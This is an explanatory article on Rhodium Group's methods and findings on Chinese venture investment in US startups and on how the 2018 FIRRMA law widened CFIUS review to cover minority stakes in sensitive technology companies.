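# Rhodium Group's research on Chinese venture capital in US technology and the FIRRMA reform of CFIUS

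## How did Rhodium Group count Chinese venture investment in US startups?

Rhodium Group is an economic research firm based in New York City that works for investors, companies, nonprofits and governments. Its databases of individual deals became a standard source on Chinese investment in the United States. In 2018, three of its researchers, Thilo Hanemann, Adam Lysenko and Daniel Rosen, showed that Chinese investors were putting more money into US startups even as Chinese purchases of established US companies collapsed. Congress was then writing the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which became law in August 2018 and extended national security review to some small foreign stakes in technology companies.

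Rosen, a founding partner, leads the firm's work on China and advised the White House on international economic policy in 2000 and 2001. Hanemann runs its research on cross-border investment. Lysenko was a senior analyst and had become an associate director by the time Enos and Walters interviewed him for the Heritage Foundation in *U.S.-China Investments and Venture Capital featuring Adam Lysenko* (2020). They published much of their work through the US-China Investment Project, which Rhodium ran with the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes understanding and cooperation between the two countries. Stephen Orlins, the National Committee's president, writes in his foreword to Hanemann, Rosen and colleagues' *Two-Way Street* (2021) that the project launched in late 2016.

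*Two-Way Street* (Hanemann, Rosen and colleagues, 2019), the project's 2019 report, lists Steven and Roberta Denning, Mac McQuown, Gary Rieschel and Jack Wadsworth as supporters. Rieschel co-founded Qiming Venture Partners, a Shanghai venture capital firm (Hoover Institution, 2025), so at least one funder had a business interest in the flows under study. Rosen sits on the National Committee's board, and Orlins used his foreword to the report to argue for keeping most investment open. Readers may want to consider this background when weighing the policy advice. It matters less for the numbers because Rhodium published its counting rules, though outsiders cannot check each entry because the deal records are proprietary.

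### Venture rounds, funds and direct investment

Venture capital (VC) is equity investment in young private companies, usually for a minority stake. Startups raise it in funding rounds, and several investors often buy shares in the same round. At the first, called the seed round, the company may have no revenue and may still be working out its business model. Later rounds fund growth, and the last ones come before a stock market listing.

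Many of these investors are funds. A fund's manager, the general partner, picks the startups and often monitors them closely, sometimes through a board seat. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, life insurers and family offices. Lysenko (2021) explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that limited partners pay the general partner fees and let it decide where to invest. Large companies also buy startup shares, directly or through venture subsidiaries, and so do wealthy individuals, known as angel investors.

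Rhodium kept separate datasets for VC and foreign direct investment (FDI). FDI is cross-border investment that brings lasting influence over a business, which by international convention means at least 10% of the equity or voting shares. Smaller holdings count as portfolio investment. Rhodium's FDI dataset covered acquisitions, new facilities and expansions. Venture investors occasionally acquire more than 10% of a startup, but Rhodium kept those deals in the VC dataset so that no deal appeared in both.

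### What the government could review before 2018

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an inter-agency body chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Before FIRRMA, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2012), CFIUS could review only deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The regulations defined control as the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company's main assets, whom to appoint as senior managers or how to handle its confidential technical information.

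No percentage settled the question. The regulations include hypothetical cases, and the outcomes do not follow the size of the stake:

| Foreign stake | Rights attached | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | May terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | May veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, plus standard minority protections | No |
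| 20% | Two minority protections and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

The 13% case looks much like an ordinary venture investment. The standard protections include the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution, and even with a board seat they did not count as control. CFIUS therefore could not review most startup stakes. An investor who negotiated strong vetoes could still be subject to review, whether the stake was 7% or 30%.

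A purchase that left a foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes was exempt if it was made solely for passive investment. An investor who took a board seat lost the exemption, although CFIUS would still have had to find that the investor had control. Lawyers had once treated 10% as a general safe harbour, but the final regulations explicitly rejected that reading, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

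Rhodium describes CFIUS's jurisdiction before FIRRMA imprecisely. In the 2019 report, Hanemann and colleagues write that FIRRMA lets CFIUS review stakes below "the traditional 10% stake threshold". Ten percent was the statistical boundary of FDI and the ceiling for the passive exemption, but it was never the test of jurisdiction. Rhodium's *Arrested Development* (2018) had similarly described venture capital and other minority investments as "not previously covered", which is true of most of them but not all. Brown and Singh were closer to the legal position in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a report from the Pentagon's technology outreach unit, where they wrote that CFIUS reviewed only deals involving a controlling interest.

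### The rules of the dataset

The appendix to the 2019 report describes how Rhodium compiled its VC figures. Rhodium gathered deals from company filings, business registries, media reports and commercial data providers, including Bloomberg and Pitchbook. It included equity rounds in startups headquartered in the United States, from the angel and seed stages to the last round before a public listing. It counted each round as one transaction, regardless of how many Chinese investors joined, and dated it to its closing.

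Rhodium's count, like any of this kind, would have missed deals that nobody disclosed. Gonzales and Ohara (2019), in *Chinese venture investments in the United States, 2010–2017*, built a separate count at the University of San Francisco. They relied mostly on press releases, a narrower range of sources than Rhodium used, and thought their count was probably too low. They wrote that the investor and the startup sometimes both prefer to keep quiet, and that many angel investments never enter a public record.

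Rhodium assigned each investor a nationality based on its ultimate owner. For companies, it used the home country of the ultimate corporate parent, and for angel investors, it used their nationality and home country. It therefore counted SAIC Capital, which is based in Michigan but belongs to a state-owned carmaker in Shanghai, as Chinese, and Sequoia Capital China, which has its office in Beijing but a US parent, as American. According to *Sidelined* (Hanemann, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a half-year update from the same project, this matches how US regulators treat foreign investors.

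This rule greatly affects the count. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) points out that Brown and Singh had labelled Hax, a programme for hardware startups in Shenzhen, a Chinese venture firm and credited it with nearly half of all deals involving Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016. But European entrepreneurs founded and ran Hax, and its money came from SOSV, a global venture firm. Classifying investors by where they operate can lead to such mistakes. Tracing their ownership takes more work but is more defensible, at least where ownership is clear.

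Rhodium classified venture funds by who owned the general partner, because the general partner decides where the money goes. Rhodium did not consider the limited partners.

When an investor's contribution to a funding round was public, Rhodium used that figure. Such disclosure is rare, and Gonzales and Ohara could identify a particular Chinese investor's contribution in only a small number of cases. When only the round's total was public, Rhodium divided it equally among the known investors and assigned the Chinese investors their shares, which it called the pro-rata value. When the total was also missing, Rhodium recorded the round at zero dollars. This lowers the investment total but not the number of rounds, so the two series can diverge if companies become more or less willing to disclose what they raise.

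Rhodium also kept revising its figures for past periods, including the first half of 2018. Arthur Dong of Georgetown University, in The Hill's *China's venture capital Trojan Horse helps it access US tech*, quoted a Rhodium figure of $2.4 billion for January to May of that year. In July 2019 Hanemann and colleagues put the full six months at $2.2 billion, less than the earlier figure for five months. By September 2020 the estimate, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2020) published it, was around $3 billion. Revisions can go in either direction under these rules. Rounds discovered late add money, and *Sidelined* warns that venture deals often surface with a lag, while finding another American investor in a known round reduces the Chinese share. Comparing two Rhodium figures for the same period therefore requires knowing when the firm published each one.

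### A worked example

Take an invented startup that raises $50 million from five known investors, one of them Chinese, and does not say who paid what. Rhodium's method gives

$50 million ÷ 5 = $10 million.

If the Chinese investor led the round and paid $30 million, the $10 million entry is $20 million too low. If the same investor put in only $2 million, the entry is five times too high. The entry also depends on how many investors are known. If five more had taken part but gone unnamed, an equal split among all ten would have produced an entry of $5 million.

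These errors cancel out over hundreds of rounds only if Chinese investors paid, on average, about as much as the other investors in their rounds. The dollar totals are too high if they mostly followed larger American investors, and too low if they mostly led. The appendix includes no margin of error and no test of the assumption. Counting rounds avoids this problem but treats a $100,000 seed cheque and a $100 million late-stage investment alike. Gonzales and Ohara still preferred to count deals, and argued that the number would be the better indicator of Chinese activity even if the dollar amounts were available.

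Some sources count the whole round instead. For the invented startup, they would report $50 million, including the $20 million to $48 million that came from other investors. MacroPolo cites figures from the data company CB Insights showing that rounds with Chinese participation raised $11.52 billion in 2015, while Rhodium's pro-rata estimate for that year was $2.8 billion. The databases differ, so the method may not explain all of the fourfold difference. But in Rhodium's own records, the Chinese share was about a quarter of the value of the rounds that Chinese investors joined from 2000 to 2018. The whole-round figure is a fair measure of how much startup financing involved Chinese investors, but MacroPolo itself cautions that their actual contribution was likely a fraction of that amount.

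### Money from limited partners

The general-partner rule can produce larger errors than equal division in tracing where the money came from. An American-owned fund could raise every dollar from Chinese state bodies, invest it all in US startups, and add nothing to Rhodium's total. A Chinese-owned fund with only American limited partners would count as wholly Chinese. MacroPolo describes a similar case in Sinovation Ventures, a firm based in China with a Taiwanese-born founder, whose US funds had mainly American organisations as limited partners.

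Rhodium's rule follows a legal logic for ordinary funds, but it misses funds whose limited partners also have control. In a hypothetical case in the Code of Federal Regulations, two limited partners each hold 49% of a fund and the general partner holds 2%, with sole authority over the fund's decisions. Only the general partner controls that fund. In a variant of the case, the limited partners can veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on startups' boards, so each of them also has control.

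A June 2018 Reuters investigation, republished by The Quint, found more than 20 Silicon Valley venture firms with close ties to a Chinese government fund or state-owned entity. One was Danhua Capital, located just outside Stanford University and backed by Zhongguancun Development Group, a state-owned enterprise funded by the Beijing city government. Danhua had invested in the drone maker Flirtey and in Cohesity, a data management company whose customers included the US Air Force and the Department of Energy. Danhua's founder, the Stanford physicist Shoucheng Zhang, told Reuters that most of the firm's limited partners were companies listed in New York or Hong Kong. A Flirtey spokeswoman said Danhua had not received a board seat or information rights.

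Under Rhodium's rule, Danhua's deals count only if the ultimate owner of its general partner was Chinese, which state backing alone does not establish. The 20 or so firms in the Reuters investigation were not necessarily all missing from Rhodium's data. One of them, SAIC Capital, appears in the 2019 report as an example of a state-owned investor. The accelerator 500 Startups, which raised part of its main fund from the Hangzhou city government, is closer to the cases the rule excludes.

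This omission matters more if limited partners are less passive than textbooks describe. Reuters' sources said that Chinese government funds often supplied a larger share of the money in smaller venture firms, and could use that position to ask for information about startups or to help them open offices in China. Such influence would normally fall short of control, but security officials were worried about access to information. The money is also hard to trace, because venture firms had no duty to disclose their limited partners and some capital passed through several layers. For example, Westlake Ventures, backed by the Hangzhou government, had invested in at least ten other Silicon Valley funds. A later memo on such stakes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists holdings of China's sovereign wealth fund, China Investment Corporation, and concentrates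 on private equity and venture funds (FDD 2022). Rhodium's rules do cover China Investment Corporation's direct purchases of startup shares.

In his 2021 testimony, Lysenko acknowledged an equivalent gap in his totals for US venture investment in China, which left out American limited partners in Chinese-run funds. He noted that foreign limited partners had put billions of dollars into such funds over two decades. In The Hill, Dong missed that Rhodium's data on Chinese investment in the US also excludes limited partners, and cited it as evidence of Chinese investors acting "as a limited partner". Gonzales and Ohara did include US funds with Chinese limited partners in their tally, but they could count only the deals because they had no information on how much of any fund's money was Chinese.

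## What did Rhodium find about Chinese money in US startups?

Chinese investors kept buying shares in US startups after 2016 even as Chinese spending on established US companies and new facilities collapsed. Hanemann and colleagues put this foreign direct investment at $46 billion in 2016, $29 billion in 2017 and $5 billion in 2018. Rhodium pointed out the contrast in a July 2018 note, *Chinese Venture Capital in the US in 1H 2018: Still Going Strong*. It estimated that Chinese investors had put almost $2.4 billion into US startups from January to May, as much as in all of 2015, the previous record year. The US Trade Representative cited both figures that November, according to Caixin Global's *Venture Capital, Faraday Cited in Renewed U.S. Allegations* (2018).

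Rhodium Group reported in *Arrested Development* that Chinese direct investment in the US was $1.8 billion in the first half of 2018, down more than 90% from a year earlier. Chinese owners also sold $9.6 billion of US assets in the first five months of the year, so on balance direct investors were taking money out of the country.

Direct investment and venture capital faced different obstacles. The Chinese government had restricted outbound direct investment and cracked down on heavily indebted private buyers. HNA, Anbang and Wanda, which had led the boom, had to sell most of what they had bought. CFIUS reviews also became stricter, and Hanemann and colleagues estimate that Chinese investors abandoned US deals worth more than $2.5 billion in 2018 because they could not resolve the committee's concerns. Most startup stakes were outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and the researchers describe Chinese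 VC as "virtually untouched" by investment screeners before November 2018.

China Economic Review's *Chinese investors focus on US tech startups* (2018) went further, presenting Rhodium's study as evidence that loopholes had let Chinese businesses sidestep the barriers. The totals give this reading little support. Annual FDI fell by $41 billion between 2016 and 2018, while annual VC rose by roughly $1.5 billion. Rhodium Group (2021) notes that much of the earlier FDI had gone into real estate, hotels, transport and infrastructure, and startup stakes are a poor substitute for such assets. The argument is more plausible for particular technologies. Hanemann and colleagues found that venture investment continued in semiconductors and other areas where direct investment had dropped sharply under stricter reviews. Even there, totals don't show whether the same investors had switched from FDI to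 VC.

### A recent flow, and a moving estimate

Rhodium counted more than 1,700 US funding rounds between 2000 and 2018 that had at least one Chinese investor. Those rounds raised $55 billion, of which Rhodium attributed about $14 billion to the Chinese investors. About 80% of the rounds took place in the last five years of that period. About two-thirds of all Chinese venture deals abroad since 2000 involved US-based companies.

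The number of rounds with Chinese investors peaked in 2015 and then fell modestly, mainly because they made fewer small, early-stage investments. The dollar total didn't fall with it because they moved towards larger, later rounds, as other investors in US startups did. In 2018 they joined more than 270 rounds and contributed a record $3.6 billion, or about $13 million per round, compared with an average of about $8 million for the whole period.

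Rhodium later revised these estimates. Its figure for 2015 rose from about $2.4 billion in the July 2018 note to $2.8 billion in May 2019. Its figure for 2018 rose from an early estimate of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion in May 2019, and then to $4.7 billion in its next annual report (Rhodium Group 2020).

Rhodium's revisions temporarily undid the claim that first drew attention. Its July 2019 estimate for the first half of 2018 was well below the new total for 2015, so the comparison in the original note didn't hold again until Hanemann and colleagues raised the half-year figure in September 2020. The full-year record for 2018 is more secure, since every other year from 2014 to 2019 is below $3.2 billion in the figures Rhodium published in 2021.

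### Who the investors were

Professional venture funds joined about two-thirds of the 2018 rounds with Chinese participation, and companies or their venture arms joined nearly 40%. Some rounds included both. When Americans invested in Chinese startups, funds joined more than 90% of rounds and companies just over 10%. The difference matters because funds mainly seek a financial return, while companies may also want a supplier, a partner or access to a technology.

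State-owned investors joined 11% of the funding rounds with Chinese investors from 2000 to 2018. Rhodium's examples include Tsing Capital, which belongs to a holding company owned by Tsinghua University, and Sino IC Capital, which manages China's $22 billion national semiconductor fund. The 11% is a share of rounds, so it doesn't measure how much of the money came from the state. It also leaves out government bodies that invested as limited partners.

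Rhodium and the US government sometimes classified the same investor differently. Rhodium lists 6 Dimensions Capital, a healthcare investor, as a private firm and the venture arm of the drug services company WuXi AppTec. The US Trade Representative named it among the leading state-backed Chinese investors in US technology, Caixin Global reported. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a privately owned firm can take government money, but the choice between them changes the total for "state" investment.

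### Health and biotechnology led

Information and communications technology attracted the most Chinese-backed rounds early in the boom. Health, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology later overtook it, with more than 100 rounds in 2018, and also received the most money. These are Hanemann and colleagues' estimates for the seven largest industries, in billions of dollars:

| Industry | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
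|---|---|---|---|
| Health, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Electronics and electrical equipment | 0.1 | <0.1 | 0.8 |
| Financial and business services | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Information and communications technology | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Automotive | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Consumer products and services | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entertainment, media and education | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

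The year headings in the original table may appear in reverse order. The 2018 figures are in the column that adds up to about $3.7 billion, close to that year's total. That column also includes the $0.8 billion for electronics, which Rhodium attributes to a large 2018 round involving the battery maker Farasis Energy.

Electronics received almost $0.8 billion more in 2018 than in 2017, about the same amount by which 2018 beat 2015 in the May 2019 figures. Without the Farasis round, 2018 would have roughly tied with 2015 instead of setting a clear record, at least until Rhodium raised its estimate to $4.7 billion.

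### Artificial intelligence and robotics

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no row in the table because Rhodium assigned each startup to one of 14 industries according to what its product was for. A company that made software for managing staff counted under financial and business services, and one that used AI to discover drugs would count under health. Rhodium separately tagged deals with about 50 technologies, and a deal could have more than one tag, so a self-driving car startup could count under both autonomous vehicles and AI.

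Rhodium Group used these tags to compare the Chinese-backed rounds of 2014–2015 with those of 2018–2019. The share of rounds involving AI rose by 5 percentage points. Life sciences gained 13 points, blockchain and financial technology 9 each, and oncology 6, while mobile technology lost 11. Robotics was not among the 14 areas with the largest changes. A year later, Rhodium Group again named health technology, life sciences and oncology as the areas where Chinese activity had held up best.

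These are changes in share, so they do not show how common AI deals were initially. If more AI companies were raising money, investors of any nationality would have backed more of them, which may explain some of the increase. Rhodium said the four areas with the largest gains had grown much less among US startups in general, but it did not say the same of AI.

Brown and Singh, who wrote the Pentagon unit's January 2018 report, did publish totals, using data from CB Insights. They found 81 funding rounds for US AI startups with a Chinese participant between 2010 and 2017, 69 of them in 2014 or later. Those rounds raised about $1.3 billion, including money from non-Chinese investors. Rounds with Chinese participants also raised $3.5 billion for financial technology startups, $2.1 billion for virtual and augmented reality startups, and $237 million for robotics startups. Nearly half of the robotics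 money was raised in 2015.

One company could account for much of a category's total. In 2016, Chinese investors joined virtual and augmented reality rounds worth $1.3 billion. Brown and Singh's list of prominent deals includes a $793.5 million round that year for Magic Leap, a headset maker whose investors included Alibaba.

AI made up about 7% of the 1,201 Chinese-backed rounds in Brown and Singh's data and about 4% of the money those rounds raised, or $1.3 billion. Brown and Singh did not estimate how much of that came from Chinese investors. If the share was about a quarter, as in Rhodium's records for all industries, Chinese investors put a little over $300 million into US AI startups in almost eight years. This estimate is rough, because their share of AI rounds may have been higher or lower. Brown and Singh's concern did not depend on large sums, because they argued that AI would underlie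 many later civilian and military products and that investment could give China early access to it.

A later study suggests that Chinese investors were more common in AI than in startups generally. *From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found Chinese investors in 7% of all US AI startups and 20% of the top ones. It sorted investors by location, whereas Rhodium traced ownership, so the two studies' percentages are not strictly comparable. The 7% and 20% are also shares of companies, and Chinese investors could have supplied a much smaller share of the startups' capital.

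### How 2% and 16% can both be right

Brown and Singh's best-known finding is that Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of US venture deals from 2015 to 2017. Hanemann and colleagues wrote that Chinese investors had invested in only about 2% of the US companies that received venture backing from 2000 to 2018. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of deals over three years and the second is a share of companies over nineteen.

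Brown and Singh's chart labels the 10–16% as a share of deal value, though it sounds like a share of the number of deals. They counted the full value of every round that a Chinese investor joined. In 2015, for instance, Chinese investors took part in 271 rounds that raised $11.5 billion, or 16% of the $72 billion that went into US technology startups that year. A few very large rounds can raise this percentage, and the prominent deals they list include a $1.2 billion round for Uber.

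Take an invented market of 100 startups. Ninety-eight raise $10 million each with no Chinese investors. The other two raise $80 million each, and Chinese investors supply a quarter of that. Chinese investors have then backed

2 ÷ 100 = 2% of the companies,

and joined rounds that account for

$160 million ÷ $1,140 million = 14% of the deal value,

but have supplied only

$40 million ÷ $1,140 million = 3.5% of the money.

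The two estimates also cover different periods. Brown and Singh's range covers the three busiest years in their data, while Rhodium's 2% includes more than a decade in which Chinese investors were almost absent. Brown and Singh's figure for all of 2010 to 2017 is 8% of deal value. They also counted investors from Hong Kong and classified some firms as Chinese that Rhodium's ownership rule would exclude.

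The two sources are much closer on the amount of Chinese money. Brown and Singh estimated that Chinese investors put $3–4 billion into early-stage US companies in 2015, and Rhodium estimated $2.8 billion. These estimates are between 4% and 6% of the $72 billion total. That range is probably the best estimate of China's share of the funding in the peak year for deals, and it is far below 16%.

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences between databases. Caixin Global cites Bloomberg data in which deals with at least one investor based in China reached a record of nearly $9 billion by mid-November 2018. That sum also counts the full value of each deal, but it would not be a record in the CB Insights data, which put 2015 at $11.5 billion. The two must have covered different deals or classified investors differently.

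### American money in Chinese startups

Hanemann and colleagues estimate that US investors put $19 billion of venture capital into Chinese startups in 2018, about five times what Chinese investors put into American ones. From 2000 to 2018, US investors put in a total of $52 billion and Chinese investors $14 billion.

The number of deals was much more even. US investors joined just over 330 Chinese rounds in 2018, while Chinese investors joined about 270 US rounds. Most of the difference in value came from a few very large late-stage rounds in China, including $14 billion for the payments company Ant Financial and $3 billion each for the online retailer Pinduoduo and for ByteDance, the owner of the news app Toutiao.

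At least nine US investors took part in the Ant round, so under Rhodium's equal-division rule the total for 2018 was sensitive to small changes in the records. *Disruption*, Rhodium's January 2020 report on venture flows in both directions, put the total at $17.4 billion, according to Jodi Xu Klein of the South China Morning Post. By May it was $19.6 billion. The $2.2 billion difference is more than half of Rhodium's original estimate for all Chinese venture investment in the US in 2018.

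The imbalance is too large for such revisions to reverse, and it also appears when counting companies instead of dollars. US investors had backed at least a third of venture-funded Chinese startups, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in their early years, while Chinese investors had backed about 2% of venture-funded US startups. AI's share of rounds also grew more among US investments in China, rising 9 percentage points between 2014–2015 and 2018–2019. Rhodium Group notes that most large shifts in what US investors backed in China followed similar changes in the Chinese startup market.

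## How did the research enter the FIRRMA debate, and what did the law change?

Rhodium's research reached Congress before the bill existed, though at that stage it concerned direct investment. On 8 December 2016, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of US-China trade, released *Chinese Investment in the United States*, a study it had ordered from Rhodium. Legislators were already preparing to widen CFIUS's mandate when Rhodium published the note *Record Deal Making in 2016 Pushes Cumulative Chinese FDI in the US* shortly before Donald Trump took office.

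On 26 January 2017, Rhodium's Hanemann told the commission in *Chinese Direct Investment in the United States* (Hanemann 2017) that he saw no "immediate urgency to change the CFIUS mandate or processes". He wanted more resources for CFIUS and the Treasury instead. But he did list early-stage technology financing among the developments that regulators and law enforcement needed the means to monitor, more than a year before Rhodium's venture figures drew attention.

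Senator John Cornyn's bill followed in November 2017. According to MacroPolo, Cornyn named a different study as an inspiration for it, Brown and Singh's Pentagon report, which had circulated inside the government since early that year. The report, which took its venture totals from CB Insights, is the clearest link between research on Chinese venture capital and the bill.

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on FIRRMA on 18 January 2018. That month, Rhodium Group predicted in *Chinese FDI in the US in 2017* that the bill would probably come to a vote within the year, but the note dealt only with direct investment.

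Rhodium's venture count first appeared in the debate in April, on a single page of its annual report on direct investment. Hanemann and colleagues had found almost 1,200 Chinese venture investments in the US since 2000, in funding rounds worth more than $36 billion. That figure was the full value of the rounds, and Rhodium published pro-rata estimates of the Chinese share only later. The page also linked venture investment to the proposals for reviewing stakes below 10%. *US' demonizing of Chinese FDI a shot in the foot* (Chen, 2018), a column in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that Eric Chewning, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the keynote speech at the launch. His speech indicates that security officials were paying attention to the firm's work before Congress voted, but it is weak evidence that the figures changed any provision.

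White & Case's *CFIUS Update* (2018) records that the Senate passed its version of FIRRMA by 85 to 10 on 18 June and the House passed its own by 400 to 2 on 26 June. The House voted on FIRRMA alone, but the Senate had attached it to the annual defence authorisation act, so the Senate vote is a poor measure of support for FIRRMA itself. Negotiators then merged the two versions within the defence act, which the House approved by 359 to 54 on 26 July and the Senate by 87 to 10 on 1 August. Trump signed the act on 13 August.

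Rhodium's July note on venture capital and the Wall Street Journal's 16 July story about an "investment loophole" appeared between the first and final votes on the bill. They may have helped keep attention on the subject during the negotiations, but the bill already covered stakes in startups before they were published. The US Trade Representative cited the July figures only in November, three months after Trump signed the law, in an update to a separate investigation of Chinese technology practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act.

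Rhodium's direct investment data had been part of the policy discussion since 2016, but the evidence that its venture research shaped the law is weak.

### Rhodium's own position

Rhodium Group set out its expectations most fully in its June 2018 note *Arrested Development*. It thought FIRRMA would have little effect on Chinese buyouts, which CFIUS could already review, but would raise hurdles for venture capital. It also expected tighter controls on technology transfers to discourage Chinese companies from building research centres in the US, especially in fields with military uses such as machine learning and semiconductors.

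The same note contrasted the bill, which had gone through a "robust public debate", with the investment restrictions that the White House was threatening under Section 301. Nobody knew what those restrictions would contain, and Rhodium worried that they would bring in broader ideas of economic security that CFIUS had avoided for four decades. Rhodium Group's *Trump Heads to China* (2017) had similarly argued that mixed signals from the administration had left investors with less assurance of due process than at any time in generations. On 27 June Trump announced that he would rely on FIRRMA instead of imposing separate restrictions.

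Rhodium accepted the bill with reservations. It had criticised parts of the original text, and in April Hanemann and colleagues objected that the text would remove a "safe-haven" provision on which investors relied. They accepted closer screening for defined security risks and argued that the US could have it and still receive far more Chinese investment, but they opposed a general effort to push Chinese companies out of the economy. In 2019 Hanemann and colleagues also warned that too much protection could harm American innovation.

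### The argument over small stakes

The security case for the bill was that investors could obtain sensitive information without controlling a company. An investor with 5% of a startup may learn about its designs, technical problems and plans at board meetings, years before a product is on sale. Forcing the investor to sell the shares afterward will not recover that knowledge. Export controls offered limited help with technologies so new that no agency had yet listed them. At the January hearing, Mulvenon (2018) argued that US rules on investment, technology transfer and exports had not kept up with a Chinese government strategy that was comprehensive and quick to adapt.

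Critics replied that venture investment was a plausible channel for technology transfer, but that nobody had shown it being used that way. MacroPolo accepted that the Chinese government wanted American technology and that Chinese funds were buying startup shares, but said the connection was mostly inferred by Brown and Singh, who gave no example of the government directing a venture investment. State-backed funds were among the least active Chinese investors in Silicon Valley, where MacroPolo's contacts said they lacked the reputation to get into good deals. The objection weakens claims about past losses more than it weakens the case for reviewing future deals, because review is meant to stop a transfer before there is proof of one.

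The venture industry's main witness was Scott Kupor, managing partner of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and chair of the National Venture Capital Association. Kupor (2018) focused on limited partners in *Written Testimony of Scott Kupor*. He wrote that they receive quarterly financial reports and perhaps an invitation to an annual meeting, where a founder might say that the company uses machine learning to find a drug against ageing but would not explain how. The general partner often sits on the startup's board and owes the startup confidentiality, and a leak would reduce the value of the general partner's own investment.

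That is a good defence of an ordinary American fund with a few foreign limited partners. It applies less well to the small firms in the Reuters investigation that relied heavily on Chinese government money, and it does not cover Chinese investors who buy shares directly. Kupor testified that the lead investor in a round often takes a board seat and that venture capitalists work closely with their companies for years. The bill's supporters were worried about this kind of access.

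For direct investors he relied on an example. A startup sells 20% of its shares for $50 million, and a foreign company takes a quarter of the round, which leaves it with

20% × 25% = 5% of the startup.

Kupor said that such an investor would not have access to sensitive information, but access depends on the rights the investor negotiates, not on the percentage. His point about time was stronger. Investors often settle a round within weeks or days, while clearance from CFIUS could take four months or more from the start of work on a filing. Startups might therefore turn foreign investors away.

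Kupor also warned Congress that attempts to measure foreign money in startups were "limited and unreliable" and urged lawmakers not to treat such estimates as a key reason for legislation. He cited Pitchbook figures in which 260 of 8,076 US venture deals in 2017, or 3.2%, had at least one Chinese investor. Those rounds raised $9.3 billion. A lead investor typically supplies about half of a round, so even if Chinese investors had led every one, they would have contributed no more than about $4.65 billion.

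His own estimate for limited partners was a guess from experience: less than 5% of the money committed to US venture funds came from China. Investors worldwide had committed about $142 billion to those funds from 2014 to 2017, so the ceiling is

$142 billion × 5% = $7.1 billion.

That is small for the industry but large compared with Chinese purchases of startup shares, which Rhodium later put at less than $3.2 billion in each of those years.

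Opponents disagreed about what harm restrictions would do. Kupor feared that capital would go to other countries, and noted that the US share of global venture investment had already fallen from about 90% in 1990 to 54%. MacroPolo thought Silicon Valley could easily replace the cash. It was more concerned that hardware startups would lose investors who could introduce them to factories and engineers in Shenzhen, where founders said a week's work was worth a month in the United States. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told a House subcommittee in April that the bill was vague about which technologies were "critical" (Scissors 2018, *Chinese Technology Acquisition Is Not About Investing In the US*).

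### From the bill to the law

Congress changed the bill considerably. The original version would have let CFIUS review almost any foreign investment in a critical technology company unless it passed a narrow test of passivity. An investor could fail that test by receiving more non-technical information than other shareholders. According to *House Passes CFIUS Reform Bill* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley, both chambers dropped a provision that would have let the committee review some transfers of technology abroad, including through joint ventures. Steptoe's *CFIUS Reform* (2018) attributes many of the revisions to the concerns of American business.

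The enacted law kept CFIUS's existing power over deals that result in foreign control and added a new category, the covered investment. A stake counts as a covered investment only if the company is sensitive and the investor gains certain access or rights.

Three kinds of business are sensitive:

- those that design, make, test or develop critical technologies
- those that own, operate or support certain critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications networks or power systems
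- those that hold sensitive personal data about US citizens, such as health, financial or genetic records

"Critical technologies" are mainly items already under export control, plus any "emerging and foundational" technologies that the government later adds. An AI company qualifies only if CFIUS finds a controlled item among the things the company makes or develops, regardless of AI's strategic importance.

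A foreign stake in one of these businesses then becomes a covered investment if it brings any of the following:

- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to either
- involvement in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, other than by voting shares

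Technical information here means unpublished knowledge that someone would need to design or make a critical technology, or that explains the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure. It does not include financial results. The law sets no minimum stake, so Kupor did not get the exemption he had requested for small holdings. An investor with a 1% stake and an observer seat can come under review. A 9% stake does not trigger review if the investor has neither control nor any of the three rights.

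He did get protection for limited partners. Haynes Boone's *Opportunities for U.S. Venture Capital Funds and Start-up Companies* (2020) sets out the conditions. A general partner who is not a foreign person must manage the fund exclusively. The foreign limited partner must have no power over the fund's investment decisions and no power to dismiss the general partner or set its pay alone. The limited partner may sit on an advisory committee if the committee cannot control investments and the seat gives no access to technical information. Rhodium's counting rule also starts with the general partner, but CFIUS must consider what the limited partners can learn and decide as well.

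FIRRMA also made filing mandatory for some deals, where before it had been almost entirely voluntary. The parties to these deals must now send CFIUS a declaration, a form of about five pages, before closing. The committee then has 30 days to clear the deal, request a full filing, open a review itself or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion on the declaration alone. A declaration is required, for example, when an investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign state acquires at least 25% of a sensitive business. Few venture investors buy that much of a startup, so the requirement that matters for venture capital is the one covering critical technology, whose terms changed twice in two years.

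### The pilot programme and the final rules

The new power over minority stakes first took effect on 10 November 2018, after Trump had signed the law, through a pilot programme for critical technologies connected with 27 industries, including semiconductors, aircraft, batteries, computers and biotechnology research. Foreign investors acquiring control or any of the three kinds of access had to file at least 45 days before closing, or risk a fine as large as the investment. Investors from allied countries such as Canada had the same duty to file as Chinese investors.

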